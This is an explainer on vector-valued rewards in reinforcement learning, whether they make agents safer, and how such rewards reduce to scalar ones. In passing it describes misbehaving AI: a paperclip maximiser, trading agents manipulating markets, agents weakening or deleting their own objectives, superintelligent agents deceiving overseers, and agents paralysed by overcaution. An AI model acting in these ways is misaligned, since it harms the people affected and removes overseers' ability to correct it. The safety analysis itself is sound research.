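# Vector-valued reward, its reduction to a scalar, and whether it makes AI agents safer

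## Scalar rewards, vector rewards and how they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that is high when things went as the designer wanted and low when they did not. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. In the standard form, each reward is a single number, called a scalar reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a vector reward, a list of numbers with one for each thing the designer cares about. For example, a warehouse robot might get one number for parcels moved and another for keeping clear of people.

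Some researchers think that vector rewards make agents safer. Others reply that the agent must still choose one action, that choosing means weighing the vector's entries against each other, and that a single number would have served as well. This reply draws on the reward hypothesis, the general claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising one accumulated number. Both positions depend on how and when the entries are combined, so this section explains that first.

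### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP as having six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

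A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same situation, stochastic if it picks at random with set probabilities, and stationary if it looks only at the current state. Each run of a policy produces a return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Tasks that end after a fixed number of steps often have no discount. The environment or the policy can be random, so returns can vary from run to run, and the value of a policy is its average return.

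Because the return is a plain sum, the value of a state splits into the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Most standard learning algorithms rest on this relation, called the Bellman equation. It also follows from the sum that every finite MDP with a scalar reward of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The agent therefore never needs to choose actions at random or remember its past, whereas with vector rewards it sometimes needs to do one or the other.

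A multi-objective MDP differs from an ordinary MDP only in its reward function, which gives a vector instead of a scalar. The entries add up separately, so the return and the value are also vectors. An ordinary MDP is the special case where the vector has one entry. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, where the operator wants a lot of power, few irrigation shortfalls and a low risk of flooding.

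Unlike single numbers, vectors can only be partially ranked, because one vector may be higher than another on power but lower on flood safety. One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front.

Take an agent with two objectives, task and safety, and suppose that it has three policies to choose from, each with the same return on every run:

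- A = (10, 0)
- B = (4, 4)
- C = (0, 10)

Policy A finishes the job but scores zero on safety, policy C is as safe as possible but gets nothing done, and policy B does modestly on both. Switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other, so all three are Pareto-optimal if they are the only options. Pareto-optimality rules out a policy when another is better on one objective and no worse on the other, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining policies to choose.

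### Weighted sums and other scalarisation functions

That choice requires a scalarisation function, which turns a vector into one number. Much of the literature calls it a utility function. The simplest is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum with fixed trade-off weights that are, by convention, positive and add up to 1. With weight w on task and 1 − w on safety, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. One of the two weights is always at least one half, so either A or C scores at least 5, and no choice of weights makes B the best of the three.

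This result does not depend on the particular numbers. On a chart with task on one axis and safety on the other, B sits below the straight line from A to C, in a dent in the front. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours policies in such dents. But it is ordinary to want one of these policies. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company with two sites that each yield one mineral and a third that yields both, in smaller amounts. An owner with two kinds of customer may prefer the third site, and if its yields are small enough, no weighted sum fits that preference.

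A designer who wants B needs to maximise a non-linear function, such as min(task, safety), the smaller of the two rewards. This function gives A and C a score of 0 and B a score of 4.

When the function that combines the rewards is nonlinear, scores no longer add up over time. With a weighted sum, weighting the totals at the end of a run gives the same result as weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them. Once the weights are fixed, a designer can therefore replace every reward vector with its weighted sum and get an ordinary scalar MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. The minimum lacks this property. Suppose a run has two steps, without discounting, with rewards (3, 0) and then (0, 3). The total is (3, 3), whose smaller entry is 3, but the smaller entry at each step is 0, so adding the step scores gives 0.

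### Averaging before or after scalarising

Chance adds a further choice. Write u for the scalarisation function, G for the return vector of a run and E for the average over runs. There are two common ways to score a policy:

- Expected scalarised return (ESR): E[u(G)]. Scalarise each run's return, then average.
- Scalarised expected return (SER): u(E[G]). Average the returns, then scalarise the average.

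The two always agree for a weighted sum, but they can differ for other ways of combining rewards. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, which is to toss a fair coin before each run and follow A on heads and C on tails. Each run then returns either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the average is (5, 5).

| Policy | Average return (task, safety) | Equal weights | ESR, smaller of the two | SER, smaller of the two |
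|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Under ESR the coin flip scores 0, because every run has a zero on one of the two objectives, so B is better with 4. Under SER the coin flip is better, with 5 against 4. The same holds when the agent can mix all three policies. If it follows A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its average scores on task and safety sum to 10 − 2b, so the smaller is at most 5 − b. The best mixture under SER therefore never uses B and splits its runs evenly between A and C. The expected minimum under ESR is 4b, which is highest when the agent always follows B. ESR and SER therefore recommend opposite policies, even with the same scalarisation function and the same available policies.

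The coin flip also removes B from the Pareto front, because dominance compares averages and (5, 5) beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Randomising fills in the dent in the front, which is why *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that linear scalarisation can reach any point on it. However, at equal weights A, C and every mixture of the two tie at 5, so the weights permit the even coin flip without singling it out. Anyone who cares about individual runs still has a reason to want B, the only policy in the table that never scores zero on either objective.

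SER and ESR also disagree under other non-linear functions. Roijers and colleagues multiply the two objectives together and compare an even gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3) with a certain (1, 1). The gamble scores higher under SER, and the certain outcome scores higher under ESR. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a three-action example in which the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the objectives. This utility is concave, meaning that each further unit counts for less. An even mix of the two lopsided actions scores log 25 under SER, compared with log 16 for the balanced action. Under ESR the mix scores only log 9, so the balanced action is better.

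The right criterion depends on whether people are affected by the average over many runs or by the result of a single run. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. SER is suitable if the employer is relaxed about lateness, because early days make up for late ones, while ESR is suitable if the employer fines every late arrival. Medicine is the standard case for ESR, since a patient usually gets one course of treatment. Roijers and colleagues note that a policy could give one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient no relief and no side effects, yet look excellent on average. The same problem arises when one of the objectives is safety. The coin flip between A and C has a respectable average, but half its runs score zero on safety, which is hard to accept wherever one bad run can do lasting damage.

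The field has nonetheless worked mostly with SER. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calls it by far the most popular criterion in the literature. When Roijers and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no work on multi-objective MDPs that used ESR, though algorithms for it have appeared since.

The function can also be applied to the reward vector of each step, before rewards accumulate. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, defend this for harms that happen at once. The risk of injury in a car crash, for example, rises steeply with the force of the impact, and many gentle bumps do not amount to one violent collision. They also compared all three placements in a small simulation, in which three workers of different skill share three tasks involving a toxic substance for a month and each worker's dose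 is a separate objective. Under ESR, the learned schedule rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly threshold. Under SER, with the same threshold function, it rotated the two more skilled workers to keep them below the threshold and left the least skilled one to take the excess. With a daily limit applied at each step, the schedule mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill. The experiment used three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms, and Mertens and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

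### Scalarising outside the agent or inside it

The scalarisation function can be applied either inside the agent or in its environment.

Rewards are usually combined outside the agent. According to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), algorithm designers usually turn the multi-objective problem into a simple MDP, for instance with a weighted sum. In Hayes and colleagues' account of the reservoir, an engineer attaches a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to each step's power output and a negative one to each step of unmet irrigation demand. The engineer then trains the agent, watches what it does, changes the numbers and trains again until the behaviour is acceptable. The agent receives only the sum. If task and safety have equal weights, a total of 5 could come from a run of A, a run of C, or a run that scored 5 on each, and the agent can't tell these apart from the reward.

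When scalarisation happens inside the agent, the environment delivers the whole reward vector. The agent estimates each action's outcome separately for each objective, then applies the scalarisation function to those estimates to choose an action. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefit as separating the rewards, which are part of the environment's definition, from the utility function, which defines the outcome people want.

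With a weighted sum and fixed weights, the same policies are optimal in both arrangements. With a non-linear function, the agent may need to remember the rewards it has collected. In an example adapted from Roijers and colleagues, the criterion is ESR, the function takes the smaller of the two reward totals, and the agent has one choice left, between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, the first option brings it to (7, 7) and the second to (3, 8), so it should take the first. If it has collected (5, 0), the first brings it to (9, 4) and the second to (5, 5), so it should take the second. The environment's state is the same in both cases, so the agent has to keep track of its totals to choose well. The environment's state together with such a memory is called an augmented state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After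 Deployment* (2026) adds that multi-objective Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best, may need the accumulated reward when choosing, even in a deterministic environment.

SER is even harder to work with. The even split between A and C is good only as a whole, because A and C each have a minimum of zero on their own. An agent that scores one action at a time would give both a score of zero, which is why *AETDICE* optimises SER over the entire policy at once.

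Some agents receive a vector reward and combine its entries themselves. Which of these agents could a designer replace with agents that maximise a single number? Where such a replacement exists, does its existence show that the vector made the agent no safer?

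## The case that vector rewards are safer

Much of the safety case for vector rewards grew out of a dispute about how intelligence arises. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that an agent maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could develop perception, language, social skills and even general intelligence, because it needs them to get the reward. The reward hypothesis is a different claim, about which goals a single number can express. Silver and colleagues also suggested that the choice of reward may matter little. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects may have to learn to classify pebbles and understand tides to collect as many as it can. It may also need to quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, or build a corporation to collect pebbles.

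Silver and colleagues meant the example to show how much ability a simple reward could produce, but Vamplew and colleagues saw a danger in it. They compared the pebble agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent agent that enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource to make as many paperclips as possible. The pebble agent's reward likewise counts only pebbles, so the agent loses no reward if its quarrying ruins a coastline, and it can always earn more by collecting another pebble.

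In their 2023 summary, Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if scalar rewards are enough to produce general intelligence, they are not enough to produce an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that serves human interests.

But the pebble example shows only that leaving safety out of the reward is dangerous. A designer could also include safety in a scalar reward, and Silver and colleagues had already written that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and even an aversion to risk. The case for vectors therefore depends on more specific claims about what separate objectives make possible.

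### Other objectives as brakes

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley make the simplest of these claims in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post for an AI safety audience. They argue that rewarding other objectives alongside the primary one makes unsafe behaviour less likely. The twelve-author paper gives an everyday example of software agents that store and trade the solar power of individual households. An agent rewarded only for comfort and low bills may learn to submit bluff bids or manipulate the market. A second reward for honest dealing would count against such bids.

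In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert start from low-impact reinforcement learning, which pairs a primary objective with a safety objective of changing as little else as possible. They extend this to many objectives, each of which acts as a safety objective against the others. They aim to prevent Goodharting, which means pushing a measure so hard that it no longer tracks what people cared about. For example, an agent that maximises human happiness might lock people in a pleasant cage, but a separate objective for human autonomy would count against that. They doubt that one broad instruction such as "fulfil human preferences" could give the same protection, because any version concrete enough to act on may miss something important. Using many objectives has a similar limitation, since it protects only what designers have thought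 to include.

How well one objective restrains another depends on how the agent combines them. Suppose the pebble agent gives equal weight to pebbles and good conduct, and a serious violation lowers its conduct score by 100 points. It will commit the violation whenever that yields more than 100 extra pebbles. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points only raises the threshold to 10,000 pebbles, and an agent capable of building a corporation may well find a violation that yields more than that.

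Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a version of this point. Their model agent chooses between completing a task and keeping a rule of conduct, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the two. As the task becomes more valuable, the probability that the agent breaks the rule approaches one, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. Giving the task zero weight prevents this, but the agent then neglects the task even where people want it done. They conclude that adding objectives doesn't solve the problem by itself.

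In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about language models. When developers add up scores for helpfulness and safety, a high score on one can hide a serious violation on the other. Bao and colleagues therefore want to combine vector objectives with hard limits or a lexicographic ordering, in which helpfulness counts only between options that tie on safety. Brennan and colleagues find that an absolute prohibition is valuable when one violation could end a deployment, but that a mistaken prohibition can also be very harmful, because experience cannot correct it.

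These results count against fixed weighted sums, which Vamplew and colleagues reject too. They also show that the brake comes mainly from the rule for combining the objectives. A vector reward combined by a weighted sum gives the agent no stronger brake than a scalar reward does.

Smith and colleagues also concede that if two objectives often conflict, the agent may be able to raise its overall score by weakening or deleting one of them. For example, an agent that keeps losing pebbles to its conduct objective would collect more without that objective. Single-objective agents may also have reasons to tamper with their rewards, but when there are several objectives, each can become a reason to tamper with the others. They list this as an unsolved problem. It matters most for very capable agents, the kind the paperclip comparison was about.

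### Specifying several simple rewards

Designers might also make fewer mistakes with separate rewards than with one composite reward. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, Mannion, Heintz and colleagues ask what penalty a self-driving car should get for hitting street furniture. The designer could pick −10, −100 or −1,000,000, and has no principled way to choose. Yet the choice affects everything else the car does, because the penalty is added to its rewards for speed and comfort.

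Mannion and colleagues suggest splitting the decision in two. The environment would report only whether an event happened, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no, and a separate utility function would set how good or bad each event is. The first part is close to a factual question, which engineers can answer. The second is a value judgement, and Vamplew and colleagues think other people should make it, since the engineers are probably not ethicists or legal experts and may not be responsible for how the car is used. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues add that a designer could include several independently specified rewards to further protect against mistakes in any one of them.

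The evidence that vector rewards make specification easier is thin. The post reports that in its authors' own work on side effects, single-objective agents needed much more tuning than multi-objective ones to find a safe policy for some problems. The comparison is relevant, but it comes from advocates of the multi-objective approach and applies only to some of the problems they tried.

Splitting the decision also doesn't remove its harder part, because someone must still compare a collision with a late arrival. Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem: the objectives need suitable relative scales, or one will dominate. Suppose the car's vector records collisions as 0 or 1 and travel time in seconds. With equal weights, the car would accept a collision to save two seconds.

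Researchers have proposed several ways to find better trade-offs. Mannion and colleagues point to work by Zintgraf and colleagues, who asked experts to compare pairs of outcomes and used the answers to model the experts' preferences in a traffic problem with 11 objectives. Brennan and colleagues would instead let the agent learn from experience which action people reward in each situation. In their model, the agent's policy converges on the trade-offs that people reward, but later training that rewards only task completion can undo this learning.

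### Deferring when a trade-off is unfamiliar

No utility function will anticipate every situation, so Vamplew and colleagues want agents to detect when it is unclear which trade-off people would choose. Their example is an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. The control system correctly identifies the parrot as an animal, but it has never had to balance animal safety, human safety, damage to products and continued production. It should leave the decision to a responsible person or, if it can't reach one, shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system has to act on its best guess and report the case. People can then judge whether they would have wanted it to act that way.

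Separate objectives help here because they let the agent identify what it is unsure about. With only a total, it couldn't tell that its uncertainty came from an unfamiliar conflict between a bird and a day's production.

But a vector alone won't make the agent defer. With a fixed utility function, the factory system would score its options, including any that involve the parrot, and take the best one. To defer, it also needs an estimate of how uncertain it is about that function and a rule for when to stop. Vamplew and colleagues say that probabilistic methods could supply the estimate, but give only an outline and no experiment.

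Bao and colleagues make a similar proposal for language models, which they think should ask for clarification or refer a case to people when important information is missing. For example, if a cybersecurity expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability, a good response might ask whether the expert has authorisation before refusing or complying. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and gave them to four current models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The test, which they present as a small demonstration, suggests that deferral is rare in existing models, but it can't show that vector rewards would make it more common.

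An agent can also defer too much. Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with many objectives and very cautious settings might never act, because every option makes something worse. They add that this paralysis could be useful if it prompts the agent to ask a person for help. That works when conflicts are rare, but if a factory stopped for every minor conflict, its owners would soon make the agent less cautious.

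### The review-and-adjust cycle

Vamplew and colleagues don't expect anyone to specify an agent's objectives correctly at the first attempt. People disagree about ethics, and their priorities change over time. They therefore propose a repeating cycle, building on earlier work by Hayes and colleagues:

1. **Learn.** The agent learns or plans a set of policies that are optimal under different utility functions. The field calls this multi-policy learning.
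2. **Select.** The agent picks the policy that best fits its current utility function, possibly with feedback from users.
3. **Execute.** The agent follows that policy.
4. **Review.** An overseer examines the outcome and the agent's explanation of its choice, either after an incident or as part of a regular inspection.

Suppose the factory system kept the line running and the parrot was hurt. The fix depends on what went wrong. If the system predicted the injury correctly but gave it too little weight, the overseer can select another of the learned policies without retraining. If the system predicted that the parrot would escape unharmed, its estimates were wrong and it needs more training with the same objectives. If animal safety was never among its objectives, engineers have to add it and change the system itself.

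The cycle relies on two other claimed advantages of vector rewards, that the agent can explain its choices in terms of its objectives and that people can change its priorities after training. It also requires the overseer to foresee roughly what a newly selected policy will do. Smith and colleagues doubt that more objectives make this easier, because the number of ways in which objectives can combine grows exponentially. Even if each objective could only be satisfied or not, ten of them would allow 1,024 outcomes. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues expect that more objectives will also require more computation.

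The choice of overseer may matter more than either problem. Vamplew and colleagues allow the overseer to be a person, another AGI or the agent itself, but an agent that reviews its own conduct may repeat the misjudgement that caused the incident. They also acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive human overseers or behave in ways too complex for people to understand. They still think oversight is worth attempting. They expect a multi-objective agent to be more transparent than a single-objective one, but don't claim this would make a superhuman agent manageable.

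### What the agent wants and how it is built

Some of these claims concern how the agent's objective ranks possible outcomes. They include the idea of objectives as brakes and Smith and colleagues' argument that each objective guards against excessive pursuit of the others. An agent leaves the coastline alone because its objective ranks an intact coastline above some extra pebbles, however many reward channels went into that ranking.

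Supporters also claim that designers can specify each objective separately, and that people can later get explanations of the agent's choices and change its priorities. In a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said he liked the approach because a person can inspect the vector, and can change the scalarisation function while the agent is running. He thought a single objective function, however complicated, could offer neither.

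An agent will defer on an unfamiliar trade-off only if it ranks handing over the decision above guessing and its designers have given it some way to recognise that the trade-off is unfamiliar.

Some benefits of the second kind don't require the agent to receive a vector. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), who had both co-written *Reward is enough*, grant that a single reward signal does not seem, at first, to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They propose a neural network that selects and combines signals from the environment according to the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination as the user reports how satisfied they are. People could change the system's priorities, but the agent would still receive a single number.

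## The reply that a vector-reward agent is a scalar maximiser

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, has long held the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of everything people mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates Sutton's statement of the idea to 2004. For a chess program, the number could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. For a robot in a maze, it could be −1 for every step until the robot gets out.

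Sutton applies the hypothesis to people as well as machines. Taha describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas extended it to moral judgement. For example, someone may pick up litter partly because others approve. The number being maximised is not the same as pleasure, since an athlete may endure painful training to reach a later goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

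If the hypothesis is right, a problem with several objectives is a single-objective problem whose scalar reward has not been fully specified. Vamplew and colleagues report that, after they presented their work in 2015, Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They disagree with him and do not give his reasons, so the case for his remark has to rest on the hypothesis itself.

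Each side also claims to have the more general theory. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case, which a good enough method for scalar rewards would also solve. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so the scalar problem is the special case. Every scalar problem is therefore already a vector problem, and the dispute depends on whether every vector problem can also be converted into a scalar one. If it can, each problem is a special case of the other, and neither is more general.

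### Byrnes's question and Smith's answer

Steven Byrnes stated the reply briefly in a comment on the post by Smith and colleagues. Suppose an agent computes a vector of values V and combines its entries with a scalarisation function S. Byrnes asked whether one could equally say that the agent does ordinary single-objective learning with the objective S(V). He liked the approach for what people could inspect and change in it, and was mainly checking that he had understood it.

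Smith answered that his agent combines the objectives only when it selects an action, after learning a separate estimate for each one. He thought the label was a matter of semantics, but would have accepted Byrnes's description if the agent had combined the objectives in the reward.

Where the combination happens can change what the agent does. In the running example, A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10) for task and safety. Suppose one action leads to A or C with equal probability, another leads to B, and S takes the smaller entry. An agent of Smith's kind applies S to its average estimates, as SER does, and takes the gamble because it scores 5 and B scores 4. An agent that instead receives the smaller total as its reward at the end of each run follows ESR and chooses B, because the gamble always scores 0. Both agents use the same S, but V is an average for the first and the result of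 a single run for the second.

Smith and colleagues expect that applying the function to each step's reward will make the agent more cautious, because good steps can't average out a bad one before the function is applied, but will also slow learning.

Smith's answer therefore shows that Byrnes's S(V) is ambiguous. It doesn't refute the description of the agent as a scalar maximiser, since the agent still picks the gamble by comparing 5 with 4. The reply requires only that some scalar reward fits the agent's choices, and that reward may differ from the one a designer would get by applying S to the reward vectors.

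### The safety argument in five steps

Sutton's hypothesis is about goals and Byrnes's question was about terminology. To turn them into an argument that vector rewards do not make agents safer takes some further premises:

1. An agent with vector rewards still has to choose between policies, and each choice settles how much of one objective it will give up for another.
2. If its preferences are consistent, some scalar reward ranks all policies in the same order.
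3. An agent that maximised that scalar reward would therefore behave in the same way.
4. Two agents that behave in the same way in every situation are equally safe.
5. So every consistent vector-reward agent has an equally safe scalar-reward counterpart, and the vector itself adds no safety.

The first premise is hard to deny. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) considers a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi has to choose a route, even though its designers may feel that no single number could capture that balance. If it accepts a two-minute delay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, but refuses the same delay to avoid a risk a tenth as large, its choices imply a trade-off between delay and collision risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

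The second premise is a mathematical claim. A reduction, which replaces a vector-reward problem with a scalar-reward one, can preserve either the whole ranking of policies or only the best policy. The argument requires the whole ranking, because learning agents often don't reach the best policy, and two objectives with the same best policy may rank the others differently. Four constructions support the second premise, but some preserve more of the ranking than others.

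### Paying the combined total at the end of a run

Two kinds of scalarisation are easy to reduce to a scalar reward because they give one number per step. One is a fixed weighted sum. The other is a non-linear function that the designer applies to each step separately, which Mertens and colleagues describe as the default approach in single-objective learning. Both reductions keep the whole ranking of policies, because the scalar return of every run is exactly the quantity the designer wanted to average.

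Under ESR, which applies the function u to each run's totals and then averages, the reduction takes more work. Vamplew and colleagues describe how to do it for tasks that end, although they don't recommend it:

1. A program outside the agent keeps a running total for each objective.
2. The agent receives a reward of zero on every step except the last.
3. On the last step, the program applies u to the totals and pays the agent the result.
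4. Throughout the run, the agent sees the running totals as well as the environment's state.

Without discounting, the agent's return for a run is now u(G), where G is the run's vector of totals. Its average return is E[u(G)], which is the ESR score. This holds for every policy, so the reduction ranks them all in the same order as the ESR score does.

The agent receives its reward at the end of the run because an earlier reward might be wrong. Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that should maximise one objective as long as the total for a second reaches a threshold. That total may reach the threshold halfway through a run and then fall below it again, so the condition can only be checked at the end.

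The last item is the augmented state described earlier, which the agent needs to choose well. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* shows why with a two-step example. On the first step, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does. On the second, it chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and its score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers the first reward can always choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), for a score of 4. An agent that sees only the environment's state picks the same reward again half the time and finishes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which scores 0, so its average score is 2. With the totals added to the state, an ordinary scalar learner can find the better policy.

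Vamplew and colleagues object that a reward which is zero until the very end makes learning slow. *AETDICE* removes much of the force of this objection by spreading the payment over the run. After each step, the agent receives the amount by which that step changed u of the running totals. Suppose the reward vectors are (2, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 0), and u takes the smaller total:

| Step | Reward vector | Running totals | Smaller total | Scalar reward |
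|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (2, 4) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 0) | (6, 4) | 4 | 2 |

The scalar rewards add up to 4, the smaller of the final totals. The intermediate values cancel, so this holds for any sequence of rewards. *AETDICE* proves that the agent's expected total scalar reward equals the ESR score for every policy that can see the running totals and the time step. Existing scalar algorithms, including ones that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, need only minor changes to use the new reward.

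This memory may give the agent far more situations to learn about, because the running totals can take any number of values even if the environment has only a few states. The agent also has to keep receiving rewards after training to update the totals. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* gives the example of robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids. They see the world through cameras, but engineers may need motion-capture equipment, thermal cameras or accelerometers to work out the rewards during training. A robot that relies on running totals would still need that equipment after deployment.

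A learned model could estimate the missing rewards, but that may change which policy is best. In the two-step example, the model would estimate the first reward as its average, (2, 2), so the agent could not tell which reward it had received and would again score 2 on average. If another route guaranteed a total of (3, 3), the agent should take it, even though that route is worse for an agent that can see its rewards.

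The agent needs rewards after training because of the non-linear function, and its scalar version needs the same totals for the same reason. This need is therefore not an objection to the reduction, although Vamplew and Foale present it in their paper as a difference between multi-objective and conventional learning.

Vamplew and colleagues also ask why the agent should not learn directly from the totals if it must see them all anyway. This may well be a good reason to build a vector-reward agent, but it is not an objection to the second premise, which is only that a matching scalar reward exists.

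This construction works for ESR but not for SER. SER applies u to the average return over many runs, and no single run contains that average, so a designer can't give the result as a reward at the end of a run.

### Consistent preferences as a scalar reward

The construction above starts from a vector of objectives and a known function u, but a more general one starts only from preferences between possible runs. It relies on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

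A plain ranking of outcomes isn't enough to guide decisions under uncertainty. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that someone who prefers x to y and y to z may still not know whether to take y for certain or an even chance of x or z. That depends on how much better x is than y. The theorem therefore starts from preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each outcome a probability. It has four axioms:

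1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not allowed.
2. Transitivity: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. Preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence: someone who prefers X to Y still does so when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing, Z, instead.
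4. Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but the person choosing hasn't seen the result. If it landed heads, they get Z whatever they choose. If it landed tails, they get whichever of X or Y they chose, and they prefer X. So they should choose X before seeing the coin.

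Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each outcome a number so that the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher average utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof also shows how to find the numbers without asking the designer how many units of safety a unit of task reward is worth. Suppose a designer prefers policy B to A and A to C, and each policy's outcome never varies between runs. The designer gives B a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, then states what chance of B, with C otherwise, would be exactly as good as A for certain. If the answer is 30%, A has a utility of 0.3. An even chance of A or C then has a utility of 0.15, so the designer should prefer A for certain to that gamble.

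Utilities of whole runs are not yet rewards, which arrive step by step. Bowling and colleagues close the gap with a short definition. Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let t be the next step. The reward for t is the change it makes to the utility of the history:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

As in *AETDICE*, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward for a run is the utility of the whole run minus the utility of an empty history. The utility of an empty history is the same for every policy, so the policy with the higher expected total has the better gamble over runs, and the reduction keeps the whole ranking. For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if it stays at least as good from some point onwards.

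Because the preferences are about histories, the same reward works in every environment. A new environment changes how likely each history is, but not how good it is. This suits the safety argument, which requires the two agents to behave alike in every situation.

The drawback is that r depends on the whole past. Suppose the utility of a run is the smaller of its two totals, and the next step brings (0, 3). If the totals so far are (3, 0), that step raises the smaller total from 0 to 3, so the reward is 3. If they are (0, 3), the smaller total stays at 0, so the reward is 0. Here the agent only has to remember two totals, but other preferences could depend on any detail of the past. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

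### When the reward can ignore the past

Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences have one, and found that they need a fifth axiom:

5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and that factor depends only on the step.

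The added step can leave the gap unchanged, shrink it or eliminate it, but it can't widen or reverse it. The factor γ(t) acts as the discount factor. When it is 1, the axiom compares two gambles. One is an even chance of "t, then future A" or "future B". The other is an even chance of "t, then future B" or "future A". The gambles differ only in which future the step delays, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them even if it much prefers A to B.

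With the first four axioms already supplying a utility function, the fifth becomes an equation:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty future, in which nothing further happens, and give it a utility of 0. Write r(t) for the utility of step t on its own. The equation becomes:

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The value of a run is thus the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying the same rule to each later step gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. If the discount factor γ is constant, this is the ordinary discounted return. Preferences have a Markov reward of this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, a result Bowling and colleagues call the Markov Reward Theorem. The reduction again keeps the whole ranking, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from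 the preferences.

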